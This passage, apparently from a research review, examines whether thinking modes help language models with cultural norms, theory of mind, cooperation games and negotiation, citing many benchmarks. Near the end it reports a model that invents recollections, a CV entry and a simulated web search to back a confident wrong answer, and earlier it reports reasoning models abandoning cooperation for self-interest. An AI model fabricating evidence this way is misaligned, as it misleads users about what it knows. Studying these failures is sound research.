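### Three levels of difficulty

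Models answer each question in three forms:

- Easy: the model picks the best of the four greetings.
- Medium: the model sees each greeting separately and judges whether it is appropriate. It has to get all four right.
- Hard: the model sees no options and describes what the man should do. A small model trained for the job then decides whether the reply follows each norm, breaks it, or leaves it open.

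Leading models score over 90% on the Easy form. Picking the right greeting may not require much knowledge of Afghanistan, because the hand on the chest is clearly the most careful of the four.

On the Medium form, where there is nothing to compare, the best score is 53%. This understates accuracy on individual greetings, because a model must get all four right. A model that judged each greeting correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would score 0.85⁴ = 52%. Tossing a coin for each greeting would score about 6%.

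Hard scores run from −100 to 100 and aren't percentages. A reply gains points for each norm it follows, loses points for each one it breaks, and loses some for each one it doesn't address. Leading models broke a norm less than 1% of the time and failed to address one roughly 25% to 45% of the time. If a model recommends the hand on the chest but never mentions winking, it may lose points even though its advice is good. The Hard form therefore partly measures how thorough a reply is. The small model that marks the replies agreed with people on 81% to 86% of judgements about replies from models it hadn't seen in training.

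### Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off and on

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, three times in each mode.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, average | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Medium, average | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| Hard, average score | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| Easy, right at least once in three attempts | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Medium, right at least once in three attempts | 54.7% | 62.4% |

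Thinking lowered all three averages. With more than 5,000 questions, the fall of 3.5 points on the Medium form is unlikely to be chance.

The last row is more informative than the averages. Without thinking, the model gave nearly the same answers every time, so three attempts were hardly better than one. With thinking, it answered more questions correctly at least once but was less likely to be right on any one attempt. Thinking evidently led it to some right answers it never reached otherwise, and away from others it would have given. Most users see only one attempt, so on average they would be slightly worse off with thinking.

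Some of the extra variation may come from the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers fixed this setting where they could and otherwise used each model's default. If it differed between the two modes of Claude Sonnet 4, that alone could have made the model's answers vary more.

The researchers also compared models of several sizes with thinking on and off. In that comparison, thinking raised the average scores slightly, while increasing model size helped consistently. So the effect of thinking on this test ranges from a small gain to a small loss.

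Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence, and here the results are mixed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has the highest Hard score, 59.9, but the highest Medium score is from GPT-5.2, which the researchers list as answering without reasoning.

### Gaps between countries

An average can hide large differences between countries. In the comparison across model sizes, thinking widened the gap between the best and worst countries on the Easy and Medium forms. For Claude Sonnet 4, thinking narrowed the gap on the Medium form from 48.2 to 37.6 points, while the gap on the Hard form, which uses a longer scale, stayed at about 79 points.

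The gap between the best and worst of 53 countries is a noisy measure because it depends on only two countries, and each has only about 100 questions, or 50 in some cases. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each Medium question correctly in every country, luck alone would produce a gap of more than 20 points. The standard deviation is steadier because it uses all 53 countries. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the Medium form, it fell from 10.6 points without thinking to 9.1 with it. Thinking clearly leaves most of the unevenness between countries in place, and the evidence doesn't support a general claim that it makes models more or less even-handed.

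Most models also do worse on the same countries. When the researchers ranked the countries by each model's Medium score, the correlation between two models' rankings was between 0.52 and 0.76 for most pairs. This would make sense if the models' training text included little about the same countries.

### Knowing the norms and using them

A model that approves of the wink may not know the norm, or may know it and fail to use it. To separate these causes, the researchers tested which norms each model knew. Let *K* be the share of a question's three norms that the model knows, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Then

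P(correct) = Σ P(correct | *K* = *k*) P(*K* = *k*).

The first factor is how often the model succeeds when it knows a share *k* of the norms, and the second is how often it knows that share. The researchers simplified this by dividing the questions into those "with knowledge", where the model knew at least two of the three norms, and those without.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has the knowledge needed for 80% of the questions and gets 55% of those right, along with 40% of the others. Its score is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 52%. Supplying the missing knowledge would raise the score only to 55% if the model then answered every question as accurately as the first group. Better use of the knowledge it already has could raise the score much further.

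The real results roughly followed this pattern. Leading models did better on questions whose norms they knew, but GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of them on the Medium form while knowing the fewest norms. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models did about equally well whether or not they knew the norms, and a clear difference appeared only at 4 billion parameters and above.

The difference between the two groups may be larger than the effect of knowledge alone. A model is likely to have learned more norms for countries that appear often in its training data, and it may answer questions about those countries more accurately for other reasons too.

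The researchers then put all three norms in the prompt. Scores rose, and the leading models improved by similar amounts and kept roughly the same ranking. The researchers conclude that the larger models are now limited more by how they use norms than by which norms they have. This test is better evidence than the comparison of the two groups, because every model received the same norms. But some of the remaining errors may come from debatable answers, such as the one about the touch on the shoulder.

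Reasoning traces can show where a model stops using what it knows. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) sorts traces into four levels, in a test of whether models choose units of measurement to suit the user:

1. The trace contains no cultural reasoning.
2. It mentions a clue, such as the Korean word processor Hancom Office, and does nothing with it.
3. It uses the clue to infer the user's background.
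4. It uses that background to choose the answer.

Nobody seems to have sorted reasoning traces about greetings and gifts in this way. When a model reasons and still approves of the wink, sorting its traces would help show whether it failed to recall the norm or recalled it but reasoned that it could be set aside.

### Is a true/false check a good test of knowing a norm?

These conclusions depend on how the researchers tested whether a model knows a norm. GPT-4.1 wrote a contradictory version of each norm, and a model counted as knowing the norm if it called the original true and the contradiction false. For example, it had to accept that winking at someone of the opposite sex is very inappropriate in Afghanistan and reject a statement that such winking is fine there.

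This catches a model that calls everything true, but a model can also pass by guessing. If it guesses at random on each statement, it passes a quarter of the norms and counts as having the knowledge for about 16% of the questions. If it always accepts one of two opposite statements and rejects the other, but guesses which to accept, it passes half the norms and counts as having the knowledge for half the questions. Most models would do better than that through general good sense, just as someone who knew nothing about Afghanistan would probably guess right about the wink.

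Recognising a norm is also easier than coming up with it. *The Culture Within* measured this difference with norms from the same website. When told the country, Qwen3.5-27B chose the documented behaviour over its opposite 87.3% of the time, but recommended it in only 74.5% of its free replies. A true/false check resembles choosing between the two behaviours, and the Hard form resembles writing a free reply.

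The grouping also probably counts some errors caused by missing knowledge as failures to use knowledge. Each wrong greeting breaks a different norm, so a model that doesn't know one of the three norms can easily get a Medium question wrong, but the question still counts as "with knowledge" if the model knows the other two.

The check can also miss some of a model's knowledge. The norm on physical contact is six sentences long and includes exceptions for male friends, mothers and sons, and relatives at home. A model that classifies one part as wrong could label the whole statement false.

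A better check might ask the model to describe the custom without showing it the norm. *CURE* (2025) takes a step in this direction. It compares "thin" tests, which ask only for a verdict, with "thick" tests, in which the model has to explain its answer. In the thick tests on stories about manners, the score depends on whether the explanation covers the underlying norm.

### Right answers without the norm

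Larger models also did better on questions whose norms they apparently didn't know, so they weren't simply guessing. *CultureForest* examines three of these successes, and the traces suggest a different explanation for each.

In the first case, a foreign businessperson in Nepal asks for a lower price after a senior manager has formally confirmed the deal. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that this would look like bad faith and could make the manager lose face. The Nepali norm is that nobody should push for more once both sides have agreed. A model can largely derive this norm by reasoning, because people in most places expect each other to stand by an agreement.

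In the second, a man at a café in Kyiv suggests that the group greet one another in a particular order. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected this as too formal for a relaxed gathering. The norm being tested is only that Ukrainians have no fixed order for greetings, so the model reached the official verdict from how relaxed the scene was, without using that norm.

In the third, a Filipino woman leaves her mother's maiden name off a passport application because she was born abroad. Qwen3.5-27B rejected this on the grounds that the passport office requires the name wherever the applicant was born. The model therefore had the relevant fact, but the true/false check had not detected this.

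The correct answer in all three cases was "inappropriate", as it is for three of the four options in every question. A model that tends to answer "inappropriate" will therefore often be right without identifying the reason. To score on the Medium form, it must also judge the fourth option appropriate.

### Reasoning models and the World Values Survey

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tested values rather than manners. They told models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, as a person from one of 18 countries would. The score measures how close a model's answers are to the most common answers in that country, with 100 for a perfect match. In a second condition, the prompt included norms that a reasoning model had inferred from five survey questions on each topic.

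| Model | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, ordinary | 66.56 | 68.86 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 65.55 | 68.24 |
| Llama-8B, ordinary | 62.96 | 64.10 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 64.13 | 65.60 |

The reasoning version of Qwen did worse than the ordinary one, and providing the norms narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The reasoning version of Llama did better than the ordinary one both with and without the norms. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make better use of norms, because both reasoning versions gained more from them than the ordinary ones did. But the difference was only 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is weak support for a general claim.

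Each reasoning model had also received extra training on 800,000 examples, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this may have made the reasoning version of Qwen lose some of the ordinary version's knowledge. They limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning traces short.

One trace shows how reasoning can lead a model to an unrepresentative answer. The survey asks people whether they would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. Responding as an American, a reasoning model cited empathy and compassion and gave the answer that it wouldn't object, but most Americans in the survey said they would. After training on traces that drew on cultural norms, the model reasoned about how Americans tend to see addiction and gave the majority answer. The same training raised the reasoning Qwen model's overall score by 1.35 points.

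### Where other tests disagree

Several other tests allow a comparison between answering at once and reasoning first. In NormAd, the model judges whether a character behaved acceptably in each of 2,615 short stories about manners in 75 countries. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran two 2026 models on it, with and without a short written rationale before the answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with its hidden thinking off throughout, and a small open model from Google's Gemma 4 family. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* tested small ordinary models on IndoCulture and ArabCulture with instructions to work step by step. The table also includes two of the CulturalBench results from Ye and colleagues.

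| Test | Model | Change when the model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd, country named | GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.3 points |
| NormAd, country named | Gemma 4 | +5.5 |
| NormAd, rule stated | GPT-5.6 Luna | −2.5 |
| NormAd, rule stated | Gemma 4 | +4.0 |
| CulturalBench | Qwen3-32B | +2.5 |
| CulturalBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | +4.6 |
| IndoCulture | Small ordinary models, average | −3.8 |
| ArabCulture | Small ordinary models, average | −4.6 |

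These changes are all small compared with the gains thinking can produce on other tasks. For example, Ye and colleagues found that thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on competition mathematics in ten languages from 53.0% to 85.7%.

For almost a third of the stories in NormAd, the correct answer is "neither" because the test's designers paired the story with an unrelated rule. A prompt that names only a country leaves out that rule, so the model can't tell that it doesn't apply. Singh and colleagues therefore also asked for a plain yes or no on the remaining stories.

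When the models were told only the country, writing a rationale raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on these from 78% to 80% and Gemma 4's from 72% to 79% (counting acceptable and unacceptable acts equally). When they were told the rule, both scored 97% or 98% with or without a rationale. So writing a rationale helped when the model had to supply the norm itself, which fits the evidence that thinking aids recall. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each condition only once and used different software for Gemma 4's two runs.

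Without a rationale, GPT-5.6 Luna mostly erred by being too permissive. Given only the country, it approved of 40% of the unacceptable acts and rejected just 3% of the acceptable ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which always reasons before it answers, approved of only 8% of the unacceptable acts, but this may be due to better knowledge of manners rather than to reasoning.

Thinking may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's scores on *CultureForest* but raised other models' scores on CulturalBench because the tests make different demands. A CulturalBench question usually depends on one custom, so a model that recalls the custom can answer it. On the Medium form of *CultureForest*, the model has to apply three norms to a busy scene in which the wrong behaviour comes with a good excuse. Thinking for longer gives it more opportunity to accept the excuse, or to find something wrong with the hand on the chest.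 Nobody has tested this explanation, but the error rates for each option would show which mistake is more common.

Thinking can go wrong on simple questions too. Ye and colleagues print a trace in which Qwen3-32B is asked which of these people avoid during the Chinese Ghost Festival: dining out, haircuts, swimming or going out. The official answer is swimming. The trace includes the right reason, that swimming might be risky if spirits were near water, but marks it as uncertain. It returns more often to the idea that spirits might take the hair, and the model's final answer is haircuts.

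The models whose scores fell on IndoCulture and ArabCulture had not been specially trained to reason, which may partly explain the falls. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a test of Southeast Asian culture, in which models judge whether one statement supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. In some errors, the models' reasoning treated small differences in wording as signs of missing information.

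Being better at reasoning doesn't seem to give a model cultural knowledge. Ye and colleagues tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. With thinking on, the Qwen version scored about 20 points higher than the Llama version on school mathematics but about 19 points lower on CulturalBench. Turning thinking on raised the Llama version's CulturalBench score from 35.0% to 57.2%. Much of that gain may reflect how badly the model answers without a reasoning trace, since it was trained to write one first.

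Some well-known tests can't settle the question because they don't compare the same model with and without reasoning. *EgoNormia* (2025) uses video to test norms in physical situations. People scored 92.4% and most models of early 2025 scored below 40%, mainly because they misjudged the norm rather than what was happening in the video. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gained the most from a written description of the scene, but this again compares different models. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition based on the BLEnD test of everyday knowledge, ranks complete systems, which differ in more than whether they reason. One looked up regional customs, and another used a different model for each place.

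Clean comparisons of models with and without reasoning are also getting harder to run, because some recent models always reason. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro for this reason, and could only minimize reasoning in the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

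## When does more thinking make social judgement worse?

On *CultureForest*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with thinking on, but it may also have lacked some of the norms it needed. Theory of mind tests mostly avoid this problem because they ask what someone in a story or conversation believes, wants or feels, and most of the information needed to answer is in the text. Thinking should help in such compute-limited cases, and it often does, but in several studies models did worse when they thought, or when they thought for longer.

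At least three causes could produce such a fall, and each should look different in an experiment.

| Cause | What we'd expect to see |
|---|---|
| The reasoning goes on too long | Some thinking helps, more of it hurts, and stopping the model earlier restores the score |
| The model reasons in the wrong way for the task | Even short reasoning hurts, and pointing it at something else helps |
| Training the model to reason cost it social knowledge | The model does worse than before that training, even with thinking off |

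### Where does Lily think Sophia thinks the pepper is?

In one story from a test called HiToM, several people are in a bathroom with a green pepper in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves. Then Alexander puts it back in the suitcase. Lily still thinks it's in the pantry, and she thinks Sophia thinks it's in the bottle. The hardest questions nest four beliefs in this way, and the model has to choose among 15 containers.

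In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this test and two others. ToMATO has questions about the thoughts and feelings of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table shows the models' accuracy without and with reasoning.

| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
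| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |

Scores with reasoning were higher in every comparison on ToMBench, lower in every comparison on ToMATO, and mixed on HiToM. Only the Qwen rows compare the same model with and without reasoning, so they deserve the most weight.

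Thinking can raise a model's overall score while making it get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. On the 240 hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without thinking, another 49 only with thinking, and another 39 only without it, so thinking produced a net gain of ten correct answers.

### Too much thinking, or too little room to answer?

o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest level of reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. On the other two tests, the level made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM also tended to be very long, many of them 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

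Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged deliberation hurts performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks. They argue that a model can check its steps in mathematics, but when it keeps reconsidering what someone believes, it tends to lose track of that person's point of view and overwrite a correct first impression.

Part of the effect may come from a limit on output length, though. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. A token of English is usually four or five characters, so the limit falls at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where R1's errors are concentrated. A model that is still thinking at the limit never gives an answer, which would presumably be marked wrong even if its reasoning was going well. Harder questions lead to longer traces, so the limit would affect them most. R1 got only 19.6% of the hardest HiToM questions right, compared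 with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

Some attempted remedies also fit this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, up from 48.1% with ordinary thinking. That could be because it thought less, or because it now always had room to finish. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens, nearly as many as the original setting allowed. If long reasoning were the main problem, a tighter limit should have worked better.

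The output limit probably doesn't explain everything. On ToMATO, R1's errors were less concentrated in very long replies, and the reasoning models still scored lower in every comparison. For o3, the limit's effect depends on whether it covered hidden reasoning. If it did, o3 would have reached it more often at high effort. Repeating the test with a much higher limit and counting the unfinished answers could settle this fairly easily.

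HiToM isn't clear evidence of overthinking, though the effect is real elsewhere. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes accuracy as often rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer.

Listing the 15 containers as answer options also hurt the models when they reasoned. Removing the list raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking from 48.1% to 62.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's score without thinking by about five points. Gong and colleagues read the traces and found that models tried to justify one option after another instead of following the story. The models seem to have reasoned in the wrong way, although a model with no options to check may also write less and so hit the limit less often.

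Hiding the options until the model had finished thinking helped on HiToM but not on the more open-ended tests. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang. A model that hadn't seen the options guessed that the two had agreed to go to the park, which was plausible but wasn't one of the four answers. A real taxi driver doesn't supply a list of replies either, so a model's answer to him could be just as far off.

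### Steadier answers, and a few worse ones

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) is more positive about thinking. It compares a Claude model's results on a series of psychological tests with thinking on and off. The model scored 100% in both modes on the classic false-belief stories. On questions about a longer story of who thinks what about whom, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

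The difference was largest on 14 questions that the researchers wrote to mislead a model relying on familiar patterns. Claude scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without. In one question, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then changed its answer when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new ability.

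Claude failed on two kinds of altered story, both with thinking on and with it off. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see it as soon as he walks in. With thinking on, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. Its reasoning would have worked for the usual version of the puzzle.

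In another story, a boy spills flour everywhere while cleaning a kitchen, and his father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" With thinking, Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess. Without thinking, it got full marks on the sarcasm stories. One partial mistake on one story proves very little, but the same kind of reasoning could easily lead a model to miss taarof.

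De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a larger benchmark that separates stories where a character is mistaken from stories where the character is right.

| Model and effort | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
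| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning effort did not improve o3-mini's average score. It made the model more likely to conclude that people are mistaken, which is right in half the stories and wrong in the other half. A test made up only of false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement. More effort partly corrected the same bias in o1, so longer reasoning alone can't be the cause. With taarof, the equivalent error would be to treat every offer as a token one and keep pressing money on a friend who really meant to pay.

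### Predicting how someone will react

Most of these stories are artificial. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. The model reads the post and one reply, then predicts, from four options, what the poster will believe, feel or intend in the next message. In a separate task, it reads two replies and picks the one that changed the poster's mind. The study tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 with thinking off and on.

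| Model | Belief | Emotion | Intent | More persuasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.0%, 63.5% | 25.3%, 25.0% | 60.8%, 60.5% | 64.0%, 66.5% |
| 35B | 71.8%, 69.8% | 35.8%, 41.3% | 73.8%, 66.5% | 75.0%, 73.0% |
| 397B | 80.5%, 79.0% | 41.0%, 48.8% | 75.0%, 74.5% | 76.0%, 73.0% |

Thinking helped the two larger models predict emotions but slightly lowered scores almost everywhere else. With 400 questions on each mental state and 200 pairs of replies, a change of two or three points could easily be chance. The gains on emotion and the 35B model's drop on intent are less likely to be chance.

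Zamani and colleagues suggest that emotions depend on subtle cues, so careful reading helps, while people state their beliefs openly, so thinking only adds complexity. This explanation doesn't fit the task very well, because the model has to predict both beliefs and emotions without seeing the message that expresses them. The emotion results also rest on a less certain answer key, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Even when three people could see the poster's next message, any two of them picked the same emotion only 70% to 75% of the time.

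*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, offers a simpler account of when thinking helps. Extended thinking improved answers about social intent, where the literal reading is wrong and the model has to reconsider it. It worsened answers to some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, apparently because the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. The driver's "Be my guest this time" belongs with the questions about social intent, since its literal reading is wrong.

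### Tasks where thinking also hurts people

In 2024, before most models had a thinking mode, Liu, Geng and colleagues looked more systematically for tasks where reasoning hurts performance. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, they chose six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that deliberation makes people do worse, and tested models on these tasks with and without instructions to reason.

One task used Reber's artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. A wrong string differed from a correct one by a single letter, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered at once and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller set of the same problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning, while o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Most of the other models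 scored two to nine points lower when they reasoned first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not fall.

Reasoning also made face recognition worse in all six models tested. In a third task, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, and with reasoning they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice. This task is probably the most similar to learning manners. A model that puts what it has noticed into words will tend to state the broad pattern, such as "decline at first", and then apply it even to exceptions, such as the chief executive who is offered tea.

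On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between models and people. Models know formal logic, which most of the human participants didn't. They can also consider a long list of features at once when choosing. They have no bodily sense of how water behaves in a tilted glass, so reasoning had no such intuition to disrupt. Human weaknesses are therefore a useful but limited guide to where models will fail.

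These results come from short prompts to models that are now at least two generations behind. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from other tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the letters in a string. When the prompt included one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it. Thinking made no difference to Gemma 4 31B's score. The benchmark doesn't test social judgement, but the Qwen result shows that thinking can still lower a recent model's score on a task it already does well.

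Thinking can disrupt learned patterns whether or not we want a model to keep them, so the disruption is sometimes helpful. Tests of implicit social bias measure how strongly a model associates, for example, a group of people with a trait. The model may have absorbed these associations from text much as it learns grammar. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that thinking weakens some of them.

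### Talking a model out of cooperating

Cooperation is one habit that most people would want to keep. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested language models' cooperation with games from economics. In the public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so each player does better by keeping the points. But if everyone contributes, all four end up with 200 points instead of 100.

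GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 games. Asking it to reflect on its first answer had a similar effect.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
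| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

The numbers are cooperative choices out of 100. The prisoner's dilemma poses the same conflict for two players. Claude's row is the best-controlled comparison, and its effect is small. So thinking doesn't necessarily lead to selfish choices, and much of the gap within the other pairs may come from differences in training.

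The effects on punishment were less consistent. Some games let a player pay to penalise someone who had behaved badly. When the victim was a third party, GPT-4o did this in 98 of 100 games and o1 in 59. Gemini's reasoning version also punished less often, but DeepSeek's and Claude's sometimes punished more.

The selfish reasoning lowered group earnings when the games repeated. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. (These figures seem to be the group's combined gain from cooperating, which can't exceed 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players, which gradually stopped contributing.

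It's debatable whether o1 made a mistake in the single games. The prompt explained how points worked but not what the models should care about, and keeping the points does earn more. Some of the models may have treated the prompt as an exam question in game theory. In one trial, the list of reasoning steps GPT-4o wrote ended with ensuring its self-interest, though nobody had asked it to do that. Leibo and colleagues would say that listing options and payoffs is itself a norm for certain settings, and that a prompt full of points and options triggers it.

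Their theory fits less well with the finding that a few lines of calculation undid most of GPT-4o's cooperation, because they expected implicit norms to be hard to argue away. Perhaps the model's generosity was a shallow habit from the last stages of training, which teach a model to be agreeable. Li and Shirado suggest something similar, and add that developers partly modelled reasoning techniques on programs for beating people at poker, where one player's gain is always another's loss.

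This is the clearest case of the wrong kind of reasoning. The fall appeared after only five or six steps. Each step was correct, but the reasoning left out what the other players would think of someone who kept the money. A taxi passenger who worked out her payoffs the same way would accept the free ride.

### Models that bargain but never settle

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes between models meant to behave as people do (samplers) and models meant to find the best move (solvers). A realistic sampler should sometimes hesitate, concede late or settle for a mediocre deal.

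Andric had five agents negotiate regulations, such as who loses power first in an electricity shortage. They took turns to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or walk out, and after 15 turns an authority decided whatever remained open. The agents failed to reach agreement in 314 of 315 negotiations. Turning the models' reasoning on or off made no difference.

Without reasoning, the negotiators already failed nearly every time, so we can't conclude that reasoning made them worse. It did change how they failed. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning looked much more human in the electricity scenario, and someone who read only a few pages of transcript would probably have approved of it. Its agents softened their positions in 93% of the negotiations and no two negotiations went the same way, but none ended in a deal.

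The one intervention that worked was a private notebook, which the agents filled in before each move under headings for their own concessions, the other side's concessions and the issues still open. Agents using it reached agreement in 141 of 180 negotiations. Free-form private thinking of the same length didn't help in the model Andric tried it on, and neither did a ready-made summary of who had given way. In the one clean test that combined the notebook with built-in reasoning, DeepSeek still reached agreement in 12 of 15 negotiations, so reasoning didn't prevent agreement when the model also kept track of what each side had given up.

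With the notebook, the agents compromised almost every time, which was unrealistic because real negotiations of this kind in the United States reach full consensus in about a third of cases. Still, the result suggests that what a model thinks about can matter more than how long it thinks. For taarof, the equivalent notes might record how often the driver has refused and whether he has reached for the money.

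### What training to reason may cost

In all of these studies, the model could have had the right social knowledge and reasoned badly. The other possibility is that training a model to reason damages the knowledge itself. The most likely example of this is the model that Jinnai trained to reason in Japanese, mainly on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table compares it with the model it started from, Swallow, which is the Japanese-trained version of Qwen3-8B.

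| Test | Swallow | After the reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgements from Japan | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Everyday moral judgements from English speakers, in Japanese translation | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 97.9% | 85.8% |

The score fell on the translated scenarios as well as the Japanese ones, so Jinnai suspects a general decline in social judgement, perhaps because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge during heavily technical training. Wang and colleagues had suspected a similar loss in the reasoning version of Qwen-14B.

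Forgetting is only one explanation. The training also changed the language of the reasoning, and the new model trailed on science and mathematics questions in Japanese too, so it may have reasoned less well. The drop on Japanese morality is under two points and was measured in a single small model. Running both models with thinking off would help. If the gap remained, the reasoning traces couldn't be the cause, although the knowledge might still be in the parameters and only harder to recall. Jinnai's advice to include cultural and safety material in the reasoning training makes sense in either case.

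## When does reasoning become confident rationalization?

A model that never learned a norm, or lost it in training, can still write a persuasive argument for the wrong behaviour. The argument is a rationalization if it supports an answer the model was already likely to give rather than helping it find one. Researchers have mostly studied this on factual questions, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise, so there is less evidence about norms.

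### From a guess to a firm belief

One of the questions that Zhao and colleagues used asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The answer is 1993. They told GPT-OSS-20B to answer only if it was sure. At low effort, the model considered several years, leaned towards 2012, and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it went through roughly these stages:

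1. It tried out several years and wrote that he had received the award "maybe in 2005".
2. It produced support for the guess. It "recalled" reading that he became a fellow in 2005, and described the entry on his CV, which it had no way to look up.
3. It treated these inventions as independent sources, and "cross-checked" one against another.
4. It wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

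Early in the trace, the model also wrote that AAAI had named its first fellows in 2001. This was false, and it ruled out the right answer before the model had considered it.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, lists unsupported premises and their later reuse as separate kinds of error. In this trace, most of the harm came from reusing the guess. The guess alone was harmless, since at low effort the model made similar guesses and still declined to answer.

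Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked the amount of a defendant's bond at a Florida jail in 2006. It had no search tool, but a summary of its thinking describes a simulated search in which CNN, The New York Times and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million. The real bond was $3,000. With half the thinking limit, the model reached the limit before finishing the simulated search and answered that it didn't know.

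A model could do the same in the taxi. It might guess that the passenger can accept the free ride, then cite an invented guidebook that warns against refusing Iranian hospitality. Each such detail would make the reply look better supported without adding any information about Iran.

### Longer thinking, more answers

Zhao and colleagues varied the length of thinking in 14 models to see how common such errors are, counting wrong answers separately from refusals. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

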